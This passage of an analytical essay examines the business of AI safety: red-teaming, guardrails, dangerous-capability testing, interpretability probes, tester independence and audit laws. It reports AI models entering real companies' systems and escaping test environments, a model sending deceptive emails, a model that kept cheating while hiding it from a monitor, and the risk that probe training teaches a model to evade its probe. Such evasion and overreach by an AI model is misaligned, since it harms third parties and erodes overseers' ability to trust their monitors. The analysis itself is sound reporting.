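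A developer can afford such generosity because a safer model helps it sell its main product, whereas an alignment startup has only its safety work to sell. Volvo was in a similar position to the developer when it let other carmakers use its patent for the three-point seat belt, since it still earned money from cars.

Outside companies do have the advantage of independence. A bank may not want to rely on a developer's own account of how safe its model is, particularly when developers publish so few comparable results. The bank may also use models from several developers and want to test them all the same way. Gorman's question about "everybody else" also still applies, since many businesses adapt models for their own purposes.

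These are good reasons to buy testing and monitoring from an outsider, but weaker reasons to buy alignment. If a startup discovers that a rented model is pursuing the wrong goal, it can warn the customer and perhaps block some of the resulting actions. But the customer usually has to wait for the developer to change the goal, or switch to another model.

### Research is easy to copy

An alignment method is mostly knowledge, so it costs much less to copy than to develop. In a hypothetical example, a startup spends $2 million developing a method, and a competitor rebuilds it from the published paper for $50,000. If each company finds 40 customers, the startup must charge each one $50,000 to recover its research costs, while the competitor needs to charge only $1,250.

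Conjecture's work on sparse autoencoders was useful but hard to charge for, because other researchers could build on its report without paying. Research is supposed to spread this way, but that does not help a company pay its researchers.

A startup that keeps its method secret, as Aligned AI did with ACE, has trouble proving that the method works. Careful buyers will want to examine the method before paying for it, but once they understand it, they may be able to build it themselves.

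Customers need an explanation of why an alignment method should work in untested situations, but the company selling it often wants to keep that explanation secret. By contrast, a customer can measure a database's speed without knowing how the database works.

A patent could in principle solve this problem, because the inventor publishes the method and can stop others from using it. But a developer that used a patented method while training a private model would leave little evidence for outsiders. Even if the startup found some, it would have to sue a company with far more money.

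Startups can provide some evidence that a method works without revealing how it works. For example, Aligned AI could have invited other researchers to choose a new game and run ACE on it without seeing the code. Such a trial would give buyers much better evidence than the company's own benchmark, but they would not learn from it how the method would behave in far more capable systems.

A startup can also publish its method and charge for something harder to copy. It might sell the time of engineers who fit the method to each customer's systems, or build up a record of failures across many customers. Companies commonly do this with software they give away. The approach would suit Gorman's aim of spreading alignment to ordinary companies. However, a competitor that has done no research can offer the same service for less, so the income may not pay for the next discovery.

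### Companies have no budget for alignment

Large companies usually buy through departments. The head of security is responsible for preventing breaches and the head of compliance for avoiding fines, and each has a budget. Often nobody is responsible for whether an AI system pursues the right goal, so a company selling alignment must persuade someone to create a budget before it can compete for the money.

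An August 2026 forecast by the market research firm Gartner divides spending on "securing AI" into five categories (Gartner, 2026).

| Heading | Typical purpose | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI application security | Protect AI applications against attack | $508 million | $851 million |
| AI usage control | Control how employees use AI | $433 million | $749 million |
| AI governance platforms | Keep track of AI systems and show that they meet the rules | $275 million | $462 million |
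| AI gateways | Manage and check traffic between applications and models | $251 million | $429 million |
| Other | Not specified | $1,368 million | $2,292 million |
| Total | | $2,835 million | $4,783 million |

None of the headings mentions alignment. Some alignment work may fall under "other", which accounts for almost half the total, but the forecast doesn't show whether it does. In July, Gartner (2026) had forecast that customers would spend $64 billion on AI models and platforms in 2026. They would therefore spend about 4 cents on securing AI for every dollar on models and platforms, although the categories may overlap.

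Such forecasts are too uncertain for founders to plan around precisely. In February, Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) put 2026 spending on AI governance at $492 million, while the August forecast had $275 million for governance platforms. The February figure may cover more than platforms, so a founder who took it for the market for governance software could have overestimated that market by almost 80%.

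Buyers do worry about some problems that alignment researchers study. In McKinsey's survey, conducted from December 2025 to January 2026, 74% of respondents considered inaccuracy a highly relevant risk, and 72% said the same of cybersecurity. Nearly two-thirds said concerns about security and risk were the main barrier to wider use of AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions. McKinsey counts unintended actions and misuse of tools among their dangers. If an agent deletes a customer's files to free up storage, a researcher might call it an alignment failure, but the customer is more likely to call it a security or reliability problem.

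It is also hard to know whom to approach. Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, used a survey of more than 670 people from spring 2024 to find out which department was mainly responsible for AI governance. The answers were widely scattered:

- privacy, 22%
- legal and compliance, 22%
- IT, 17%
- data governance, 10%
- ethics and compliance, 6%
- security, 5%

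A founder who approached only heads of security would have missed most of these organisations. The survey came from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. AdExchanger, which covers advertising technology, reports that in more recent IAPP research a much higher share of companies, 67%, gave the main responsibility to the privacy department. The two surveys may have asked different people or worded the question differently. A privacy association is also likely to hear from companies where privacy staff do this work.

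Those departments may have little money to spare. AdExchanger reports that 48% of companies in the IAPP research lacked the budget and resources to invest in governance professionals. ISACA (2026), an association for people who work in technology audit, security and privacy, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals, and 43% said their privacy budget was too small.

In Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), 59% of organisations named gaps in knowledge as an obstacle to responsible AI, while 48% named budgets and 41% named uncertainty about regulation. A department that does not understand the problem will struggle to choose a product even when it has money. McKinsey argues that companies cannot simply "buy and install" what they need, because they must also change their policies and train their staff. McKinsey sells advice on such changes, but the survey supports its point. However,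 the share of companies with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11%, and having a policy could lead to a budget.

Gorman compares alignment to the design software that engineers buy to keep their bridges standing. Such software also saves time, so an engineering firm can pay for it as an ordinary design cost. Similarly, if an alignment tool made AI systems cheaper to build, companies could pay for it from their engineering budget instead of needing a separate one.

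Makers of bridge design software can use principles that engineers have tested over generations, so they do not have to do basic research before their first sale. Aligned AI had no equivalent principles for AI. In Armstrong's question session, the founders said they would start with research to develop them and build them into a product later.

Mauricio, the commenter who advised Aligned AI to sell alignment within a wider package of services, said a package might sell better even at the same total price. AI companies want to show their algorithms to as few outsiders as possible, he said, so they would rather hire one supplier than several. He also expected a successful package to push competing consultancies to add alignment to their own services.

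A package can also offer savings that a buyer can estimate. Gartner projects that effective governance technology could reduce regulatory costs by 20%. A company that spends $1 million a year on compliance would save $200,000, 20 times what the buyer in the first example would pay for protection against a serious failure. Similarly, a bank may have no budget for correcting an assistant that tells customers what they like to hear about a loan, but it already pays to prevent staff from selling unsuitable loans.

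Customers may, however, choose the package for its familiar parts. If the alignment work makes the product slower or more expensive and few customers ask about it, the seller has a reason to leave it out. Selling packages also puts startups in competition with large suppliers that already have the customers. Gartner expects established companies to keep their lead in governance platforms and gateways, and larger cybersecurity firms to buy many of the startups in the other areas. The new owner would then decide whether a startup's alignment work was worth the cost.

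## What buyers pay for: testing, protection and interpretability

Most safety products sold in late 2026 deal with failures a buyer can easily imagine, such as an assistant that leaks customer records or an agent that acts without approval. A company can pay someone to attack its system before criminals do, install software that blocks bad behaviour while the system is running, or have specialists examine the model's internals.

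| Product | What the customer provides | What the firm does | What the customer gets back | Usual way of charging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Access to a model or agent, and the rules it should follow | Attacks it with people and software | A list of attacks that worked, and how often | Fee per project, or a subscription for repeated tests |
| Guardrail | Live inputs and outputs, and a list of forbidden behaviour | Checks each message or action | A decision to allow or block it, and a record | Subscription, often tied to the amount of traffic |
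| Dangerous-capability test | Access to a model, often before release | Sets it difficult tasks in a simulated setting | A measure of what the model can do | Fee per project |
| Interpretability | The model's weights and some sample data | Links patterns inside the model to its behaviour | An explanation, a monitor or a retrained model | Individual contract |

Sellers usually negotiate fees in private, so outsiders have to judge demand from funding rounds, customer lists and statements about revenue, nearly all of which come from the sellers.

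### Gray Swan: attacks and guardrails

Red-teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find out how it fails. Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter studied such attacks for over a decade at Carnegie Mellon University before co-founding Gray Swan. In May, Gray Swan (2026) announced a $40 million Series A round led by the venture firms Wing and Madrona.

A customer tests its model or agent by connecting it to Shade, a program that tries attacks people have used in practice. For a bank with an assistant on its website, Shade might pose as someone who has lost a password, or hide an instruction in a document the assistant has to read. The bank learns which attacks worked and can repeat the test whenever its engineers change the assistant.

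New attacks come from Arena, an open competition in which more than 15,000 people try to break AI models. Gray Swan says it has gained over a million useful examples from the competition and uses them to train Shade and its guardrail, Cygnal. A guardrail is software that checks the inputs and outputs of a model in use and blocks some of them. The bank might write a rule that the assistant must never reveal another person's balance, and Cygnal would enforce it.

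Red-teaming can find weaknesses but can't prove that none are left. If 1,000 attacks of one type all fail, the true success rate could still be about 0.3%, because the upper limit after n failed attacks is roughly 3/n at 95% confidence. At that rate, a criminal who made 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The calculation covers only attacks like those tested, so a steady supply of new ones is worth paying for.

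Guardrails have a different weakness. Attacks are rare, so even an accurate guardrail can block more harmless messages than attacks. Suppose the bank's assistant receives a million messages a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. A guardrail that catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless messages will block 950 attacks and 9,990 harmless messages, so more than nine in ten of the messages it blocks are harmless. Buyers therefore need to know how often a guardrail blocks harmless messages as well as how many attacks it stops. Gray Swan claims that Cygnal is faster and more accurate than its competitors, but it gave no figures when it announced the round.

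Gray Swan says it has over 20 customers among frontier developers and large businesses, and that 11 recent system cards cite its work, including cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A system card is a developer's description of a new model and how it was tested. The citations are good evidence that developers use Gray Swan's tests, and they are much easier to check than the number of customers, but they don't show how much the developers pay. Snowflake, a data company that has built Cygnal into its platform, has praised the product, but it also invested in the round through its venture arm and so has a financial interest in Gray Swan's success.

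### How much of Alice's income comes from AI safety

Alice, a much larger and older company, began in 2018 as ActiveFence, which helped social networks and other platforms find scams, extremist propaganda and similar harmful posts. It started working with AI developers in 2022 and changed its name in January 2026. In August, Alice (2026) announced a $140 million funding round and said it worked with eight of the ten leading AI developers.

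For developers, Alice's researchers try to make an unreleased model reveal information, ignore its instructions or do something it has no permission to do. Businesses that use finished models can buy similar tests, then have Alice monitor the models' inputs and outputs. In an interview for *הסטארט-אפ הישראלי שעשה שינוי כיוון והפך לחומת המגן של אנתרופיק*, a Hebrew-language profile of the company in Globes, chief executive Noam Schwartz gave the example of an airline with an AI customer service desk. The airline may use models from several developers, and wants the system to answer consistently, avoid embarrassing mistakes and not be tricked by customers into misbehaving.

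Alice's older business supplies the attacks for its newer one. The company keeps a database called Rabbit Hole, which records how people have abused online platforms since 2018. A competitor can copy a published alignment method in a few months, but would need years to collect a comparable record. Gray Swan's Arena also gives that company a record that competitors can't quickly copy.

Alice says it is approaching $100 million in annual recurring revenue (current subscription income expressed as a yearly sum). That would be among the largest revenues in the field, but it includes income from content moderation, and Alice has not published how much comes from AI customers.

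Alice's growth figures do not show how much of its revenue comes from AI. The company says its AI business grew by more than 500% in two years, to more than six times its earlier size. That business would now bring in about $18 million a year if it brought in $3 million a year in mid-2024, or about $60 million if it brought in $10 million. Schwartz told Globes that the original business, moderation, had also grown, to five or six times its 2021 size. If moderation brought in even $10 million in 2021, it would bring in $50 million to $60 million today, more than half of the total.

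Alice's own descriptions suggest that its older business still matters a great deal. In Calcalist's *Alice raises $140 million at $700-800 million valuation*, Schwartz says the company has not abandoned the past but that "the future is bigger". Globes' *אחרי המהפך ושינוי השם, הסטארט-אפ שמגייס 140 מיליון דולר*, published in August, calls AI security one of the company's main sources of growth. Even a published revenue split might be hard to interpret. When the company changed its name, it listed three areas of work in *The "Secret Sauce" Protecting the Internet is Now Securing AI* (2026). The first, "Weaponized AI", protects platforms from scams, deepfakes and manipulation. Much of this is content moderation under a new label, so Alice could reasonably count the same contract as either AI security or content moderation income.

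Alice did not announce a valuation. Dina (2026), in *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship*, reports that Schwartz put it close to $1 billion, while Israeli newspapers put it at $700 million to $800 million. Investors therefore valued the company at seven to ten times its annual recurring revenue. Globes reports that investors valued it at more than $500 million in 2021. At $800 million, its value has risen by less than 60% in about five years, which is modest for a venture investment, even though Alice is one of the strongest sellers in the field.

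### Tests of dangerous abilities: Irregular and Apollo Research

Developers also pay outsiders to find out how much harm a model could do. Irregular, an Israeli company formerly called Pattern Labs, measures how well models can break into computer systems. In September 2025 it announced an $80 million investment led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, and the press reported a valuation of about $450 million. By summer 2026 it was working for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google.

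In a typical test, Irregular places a model in a simulated network and asks it to retrieve information from an invented company. In 2026 it emerged that several models had entered the systems of real organisations during these tests. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Irregular said that the invented company's name overlapped with a real internet domain and that some of the test environments had internet access by mistake.

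Anthropic was the first to disclose such cases, on 30 July. It had searched 141,006 test runs and found that three Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*). OpenAI and Meta reported similar incidents in the first week of August, and Meta blamed a "misconfiguration by Irregular". Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during tests in May.

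These were basic mistakes for a company that sells security expertise. Irregular told Hamit that the incident with Meta's model had the same cause as those Anthropic had disclosed, so one faulty design affected several clients. Detection was also slow. According to the dates in Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*, Irregular informed Google at the end of July, roughly two months or more after the May tests began to go wrong. A tester that watched its runs closely would have noticed much sooner that a model was using the internet.

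Irregular also would not say whether clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been affected, Martin (2026) reported on 7 August in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. By then, it had already told Google about the Gemini cases. Agreements with clients may have prevented Irregular from answering, but as a result, the public learned about Google's cases six weeks later, and only because the Wall Street Journal had contacted Google. Google had decided that it did not need to disclose the incidents because they caused no harm.

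Irregular says it has fixed the known problems, added safeguards and begun a paper on how to run such tests safely. Testing methods in general have not kept up with what the models can do, so it would be unfair to single out commercial testers as unusually careless. Martin points to a case in which a Claude model sent deceptive emails to real software developers during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's models also broke out of one of the company's own test environments and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

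The developers had paid to learn how skilled their models were at breaking into systems, but the accidents also showed what the models did when a target turned out to be real. Whether a model stops when it should is much closer to the alignment problem than its hacking skill is. Google says Gemini stopped each time it realised the target was real, and therefore does not regard the incidents as misalignment. Anthropic described one of its models as going to "extensive lengths" to carry out its attack, though it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own.

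Apollo Research, which a former Conjecture researcher co-founded, tests AI models for deception, such as hiding what they have done or performing badly on purpose. Apollo began as a nonprofit but is becoming a business. According to New Market Pitch's *AI Safety* (2026), it said in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation and setting up a product team, which would work first on monitoring AI agents. Such a monitor reads the record of an agent's actions and flags suspicious ones, such as a programming agent deleting a test that its code keeps failing. Companies that already use agents have a practical reason to buy this. New Market Pitch calls the effort commercially early, and it is unclear how many customers pay for the product.

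### What happened to the first guardrail companies

Large security and networking firms bought four of the best-known early AI security companies within about 13 months: Robust Intelligence, Protect AI, CalypsoAI and Lakera.

| Company | Buyer | Deal announced | Price | What became of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | August 2024 | Not announced; about $400 million in press reports | Became part of Cisco AI Defense |
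| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | April 2025 | Not announced with the deal; $650 million to $700 million in press reports | Became part of Prisma AIRS, a wider AI security product |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | September 2025 | $180 million | F5 sells it as guardrail and red-teaming products |
| Lakera | Check Point | September 2025 | Not announced; about $300 million in press reports | Became part of Check Point's AI security range |

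The reported prices add up to more than $1.5 billion. Only F5 announced its price with the deal, so the total is a rough estimate.

Companies bought Lakera's software mainly as a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model reads. The software let them limit how an AI application could respond, and Fortune (2024) reported that Dropbox, Citi and several of the hundred largest US companies used it. Lakera had also released a popular online game in which players tried to talk a chatbot into revealing a password, and every attempt gave the company another example of an attack.

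Check Point reportedly paid around ten times the roughly $30 million that Lakera had raised. If outside investors owned half of the company by then, which is a guess, they received about five times their money in a few years. Venture funds need returns like this, and they had no comparable example from a company that sold alignment.

The acquisitions benefited the founders and investors and spread the products more widely, since a business that already uses Cisco or Check Point can add AI protection to an existing contract. But the remaining independent companies must now compete with those suppliers. New Market Pitch expects simple guardrails to become features of larger security platforms and thinks buyers are moving towards products that control agents.

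Its examples include Noma Security, which raised $100 million in July 2025, and WitnessAI, which raised $58 million in January 2026 and said its recurring revenue had grown by more than 500% in a year. These firms help customers find out what data and tools their agents can reach, then restrict that access. As with Alice, the percentage does not show how large the revenue is.

Investors have also funded everyday quality checks. Braintrust, which raised $80 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $800 million, helps software teams see whether a change has made their AI product worse. A team considering a cheaper language model might run it and the current one on the same 2,000 customer questions. If correct answers fall from 94% to 90%, the team can decide whether the saving is worth 80 more wrong answers. Software companies already understand and budget for this kind of testing, and they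 don't need a view about the dangers of advanced AI to buy it.

### What Goodfire sells

Goodfire has built a business on interpretability, which Conjecture gave up. New Market Pitch reports that Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025 and $150 million in February 2026, when investors valued it at $1.25 billion. That is more than 50 times Aligned AI's valuation in 2023. Goodfire has not published its revenue, so the valuation mostly reflects investors' hopes for the research.

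Much of the work uses probes, which are small programs that read a model's internal activity. Let h be the list of numbers inside the model at one point in a reply. A simple probe calculates

p = σ(w·h + c)

where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and p is the estimated probability that, for example, the model is stating something false. Engineers choose w and c by showing the probe many true and false statements along with the activity each one produced. The customer has to provide access to the inside of the model, so this works for a company that runs an open model or trains its own, but usually not for one that rents a model from a developer.

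A probe takes little computation to run because the model has already calculated h. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, has used probes from Goodfire to detect personal information in messages. A bank could use one to flag doubtful replies for staff to check. Goodfire has also worked with the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation in California, to find out what a model trained on DNA has learned. Scientific customers like this one want discoveries about biology, and need not be worried about AI safety.

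Goodfire also uses probes to change models. In February 2026 its researchers reported training Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, with a probe that judged whether the model's statements were accurate. The model earned a higher reward when it corrected or withdrew doubtful claims. Afterwards it was 58% less likely to state falsehoods, with no loss on standard tests of ability. That figure applies when the probe runs alongside the model, so retraining alone did not produce the whole improvement. The result is still substantial, because false statements are one of the most common complaints about language models.

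Alignment researchers disagree about this kind of training. If the reward rises as p falls, a model can earn it either by no longer saying false things or by still saying them but representing them internally in a way that w·h + c doesn't pick up. In the second case, the probe detects fewer lies even though the model tells as many as before, so the model's owners can no longer rely on the probe to warn them. Critics therefore want to use interpretability only to check models, not to train them.

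An experiment at OpenAI in 2025 supports their concern. Researchers used one model to read another's written reasoning during training, and penalised the model being trained whenever it wrote about cheating on a task. It often stopped writing about cheating but continued to cheat. The experiment tested written reasoning, not internal activity, so it does not prove that Goodfire's method will fail in the same way.

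Goodfire argues that developers already train models blindly, rewarding answers without knowing what the model learns from them. Understanding what happens inside the model could let them correct a bad lesson early. To reduce the risk that the model learns to evade the probe used in training, researchers can run that probe on a frozen copy of the original model, whose internal activity the training cannot change. They can also hold back other probes and use them to look for falsehoods that the training probe now misses. Both precautions seem sensible for current models. But a model that understood its own training might learn to evade the reserve probes as well, and nobody has yet tested them against one that capable.

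Customers may not care much about this dispute. A company that buys a model with fewer errors can measure the improvement in its own business, while the damage to future monitoring would fall mainly on others. Investors are still funding newcomers such as Resect AI, which raised $25 million in September 2026.

### Attack, embarrassment or misalignment

If nobody ever attacked an AI system or tried to make it look foolish, most red-teaming would lose its purpose. Guardrails would still be partly useful, because software that stops an agent from deleting customer files works whether a criminal or the agent's own mistake caused the attempt. But the agent would still be inclined to delete files, and might find a way to do so that the guardrail did not recognise.

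A few buyers pay for work that comes closer to changing what a system pursues. In October 2026, Alice described its work for Inflection AI, which makes a personal assistant called Pi. Inflection wanted to stop its model from flattering users or encouraging unhealthy attachment over long conversations. Alice invented more than 20 characters, some vulnerable and some manipulative, and used their conversations to create training data. Alice says that Pi's "alignment score" rose by 30% after training and that the model unnecessarily refused only 1.6% of requests.

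The result comes from the seller, and its importance depends on how the score measures flattery. But flattery is a real alignment problem, like a bank's assistant learning to give customers the advice they like to hear. Inflection also trains its own model and is not one of the largest laboratories, which makes it the kind of customer Rebecca Gorman had in mind for Aligned AI. Alice's other project in the same announcement was ordinary security work for the Israeli developer AI21, protecting agents from hidden instructions.

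Apollo's monitoring and Goodfire's probes would also be useful if there were no attackers, because they look for deception or error that starts in the model. They are the strongest examples of products that grew out of alignment research. The clearest evidence of revenue, however, comes from Alice and Pindrop, whose customers mainly pay for protection from other people. Alice probably earns a large part of its income from moderating content, though the share is unknown. Pindrop detects fraudulent phone calls and faked voices, and said in April 2025 that it had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue, according to New Market Pitch.

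### Can a paid tester be independent?

A developer that hires a tester chooses the firm, decides which model it may examine and when, and usually controls what the public finds out. According to Dina, Schwartz would not tell Bloomberg which models Alice had tested, because of confidentiality. System cards may cite a tester's results, but the developer writes the card and can leave out results it dislikes.

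Testers also have few potential customers. If ten developers account for most of the market, a tester that angers one of them may lose a tenth of its potential business. The risk is greater for Alice because Google buys both platform protection and model testing from it, and a dispute over one contract could affect the other.

Personal ties can cause the same concern. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and has led its safety and security committee, while his company tests OpenAI's models. There is no evidence that he has influenced a result, but an accountant who held a similar position at a client would normally be barred from auditing it.

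Testers that also sell protection have a reason to exaggerate the failures they find. A report full of alarming failures can persuade an airline or a bank to buy a guardrail from the same company. That company may also be under pressure to be lenient with a frontier developer, which can build its own guardrails and is more likely to favour a lenient tester because it wants to release its model on time.

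Reputation provides some protection. Developers hire well-known testers partly so that others will trust the results, and a tester that approves a model which soon causes a scandal becomes less valuable to all its clients. Reputation only helps, though, if people can connect the failure to the test. Irregular's four large clients all had to explain an incident involving the company, yet outsiders still cannot tell how good its other work is.

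Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that how auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report that a factory met the limit when it did not, and the factories reduced their pollution. The auditors came from the same firms as before, so their new incentives explain the improvement better than a difference in honesty or skill.

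AI testing lacks the most useful part of that arrangement. A pollution inspector can return with another instrument, but nobody can yet measure a model's alignment directly. Some of the other parts are possible. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, does not charge developers for its evaluations, although it still needs them to grant access. Transluce, another nonprofit, helped write AEF-1, a standard for independent AI evaluations. Governments can also pay for tests, as Britain does through the AI Security Institute.

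A central fund that pays for testing and assigns testers at random would address more of the problem than any of these. But developers are unlikely to pay into it and accept a tester they did not choose unless a law or an important customer requires it.

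## Law, audit and insurance as sources of demand

An outside rule can make a company pay for harm that would otherwise fall on other people. The $100,000 safety tool in the earlier example would be worth its price if a court could make the company pay $20 million for a failure instead of $2 million. A legislature can also require companies to buy something and fine those that refuse, and an insurer can charge less to customers who take precautions.

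A company that fears a large court judgment wants to buy protection that works, while one that fears only a fine for lacking a certificate wants the cheapest certificate the regulator will accept.

| Rule | Whom it affects | What they have to buy | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | An independent audit every year | From January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Any AI company that wants an audit | Nothing | State criteria for auditors due by January 2028 |
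| California AB 1405 | Firms that sell certain AI audits | A place on a state register | From January 2029 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models | Nothing; they may run the required tests themselves | Since August 2025 |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | The services of an outside auditor or evaluator, by promise only | Signed in September 2026 |

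### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and then hire a third party each year to audit their compliance. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), California and New York have similar laws on frontier models, but neither requires an independent audit.

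The law covers risks similar to those that concerned the 2022 founders, including a model that evades its developer's control and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. But the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements and has adequate internal controls, and does not have to test the model. If a developer has promised in its plan to test whether its model can help with biological weapons, the auditor can confirm that the test took place without judging whether it was difficult enough.

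Testing firms may benefit less directly. The developer must describe in the plan how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must state in its report on each new model the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none would have to say so publicly. But the law sets no minimum amount of outside testing.

The developer chooses the auditor and pays for the work. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a developer that dislikes an audit can still hire someone else the following year. The pollution experiment in Gujarat prevented this by assigning auditors at random.

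A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If an audit cost a hypothetical $2 million, a developer could save money by paying the first fine instead. Most large developers would probably buy the audit anyway, since openly refusing would embarrass them and both Anthropic and OpenAI supported the law.

### A handful of buyers

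The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies the Illinois law covers. Google, Meta and xAI probably qualify too. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law also applies to developers outside the state if people in Illinois can use their models.

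The number of audits will grow more slowly than the number of models, because each developer needs one audit a year however many models it trains. If 20 companies train 200 models, auditors will have 20 customers.

If ten companies each paid $2 million a year, the whole market would be worth $20 million a year, or about 0.7% of what Gartner expects customers to spend on securing AI in 2026. A startup that won half of it would have $10 million in annual sales and be worth $100 million at ten times sales. That could be a good business, but Aligned AI would have needed to be worth about five times as much to give its angel investors a tenfold return after dilution from later funding rounds.

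Startups will also face larger competitors. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) points out that big accounting firms already know how to check an organisation against a written set of controls, and can hire people who understand frontier models. Specialist AI testers have the technical knowledge but mostly test models rather than check organisations. The paper adds that many testers have research relationships with developers, and that the law forbids this. The law's text is narrower. It bans a financial interest in the other party, and it is unclear whether an ordinary testing contract would count. The Malackowskis co-founded AIQA Global, an AI assurance company, so they have a commercial interest in the new profession they call for.

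In an earlier essay for founders, *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* (late 2023), Eric, a co-founder of the recruiting company RippleMatch, also expected compliance audits to be a better business than testing for dangerous abilities. He argued that software can track compliance for many customers, while the tests would need a lot of manual work for some time. He also warned that nonprofits offered free evaluations.

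A commenter from Apollo Research described how a company could shift away from testing the most advanced models. It starts with those models because they are the most dangerous, then finds that only a few organisations build them, while many customers with less advanced systems will pay well for tests of their own applications. The company can easily justify each step towards those customers at the time.

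Some sellers already use the Illinois law to approach companies it does not cover. Airia, which sells AI governance software, tells readers that compliance duties "will flow downstream through contracts and procurement". This could happen if a bank asks its AI suppliers for the same records that Illinois requires from developers. But a bank that can read a developer's published audit may decide it can do less testing of its own.

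### California and Europe leave the purchase optional

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) directs a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which would assess the risks of AI systems, and states that no company has to hire one. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the result a "voluntary flexible framework".

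A company might still buy an audit in case somebody sues it. Under SB 813, an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm from AI. The company could use the audit to argue that it had been careful, but could still lose.

The first version of the bill offered much more. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), it would have given companies civil immunity for harm caused by AI that a state-designated private body had certified. If a company had a 2% chance each year of losing a $50 million lawsuit, complete immunity would be worth up to $1 million a year to it. An audit that reduced that chance to 1.8% would be worth $100,000 a year.

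Immunity would therefore have created far more demand for audits, but the people harmed by the AI would have borne the loss. A certificate would have been worth $1 million to the company even if the system was no safer than before. The final law makes audits harder to sell, but it leaves companies with a reason to avoid the harm itself.

BSA, which represents software companies, welcomed amendments in August that made audits optional and dropped plans for a new state commission and minimum standards. It still considered California's framework premature.

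The other law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, unregistered firms may not offer, sell or conduct the audits the law covers. Accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the requirements. The register is a mild form of the licensing that Akerlof discussed as a remedy for hidden quality. Customers will be able to see who an auditor is and report misconduct, but registration does not show that the auditor's tests are good.

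Legislators also relaxed one of the independence rules. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, while the final version bars only people still taking part in the audit. BABL AI, an audit firm whose chief executive testified for the bill, stands to gain from a register that keeps unregistered competitors out. Customers may also benefit if the excluded firms are the careless ones.

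The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, attack them to find weaknesses and report serious incidents. Developers may do the testing in-house. A voluntary code of practice also calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when a developer cannot find a qualified one.

Rules about how companies use AI may eventually produce more customers than rules about frontier models. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that the EU requires conformity assessments for certain high-risk systems, and that Vietnam requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment. Such rules can apply to hospitals and lenders that don't train frontier models, which are closer to the ordinary companies Gorman wanted to reach. However, a conformity assessment doesn't have to involve an outside firm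 or test the system's goals.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company should control its models during training and use, have an internal team check the controls, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to assess them, and appoint a board committee to make sure staff fix any problems.

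Under the accord, the companies should monitor alignment as well as dangerous capabilities, and an outside auditor is supposed to assess whether the monitoring works. This gives alignment researchers a clearer role than the Illinois law does, because an auditor can hardly judge a monitor meant to detect deception without understanding how a model might deceive it.

But the accord, which Trump called morally binding, creates no legal duty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord also appoints no common auditor and prescribes no testing method. A company could therefore commission months of technical work or pay for a short document review, and claim to have kept the promise either way.

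In early October, about a week after the signing, it was unclear whom the companies would hire. They might argue that their existing contracts with testers already meet the commitment, in which case the accord would produce no new sales. Illinois will probably require audits from most of the signatories in 2028 anyway, so the accord's main commercial effect may be to bring some of that spending forward.

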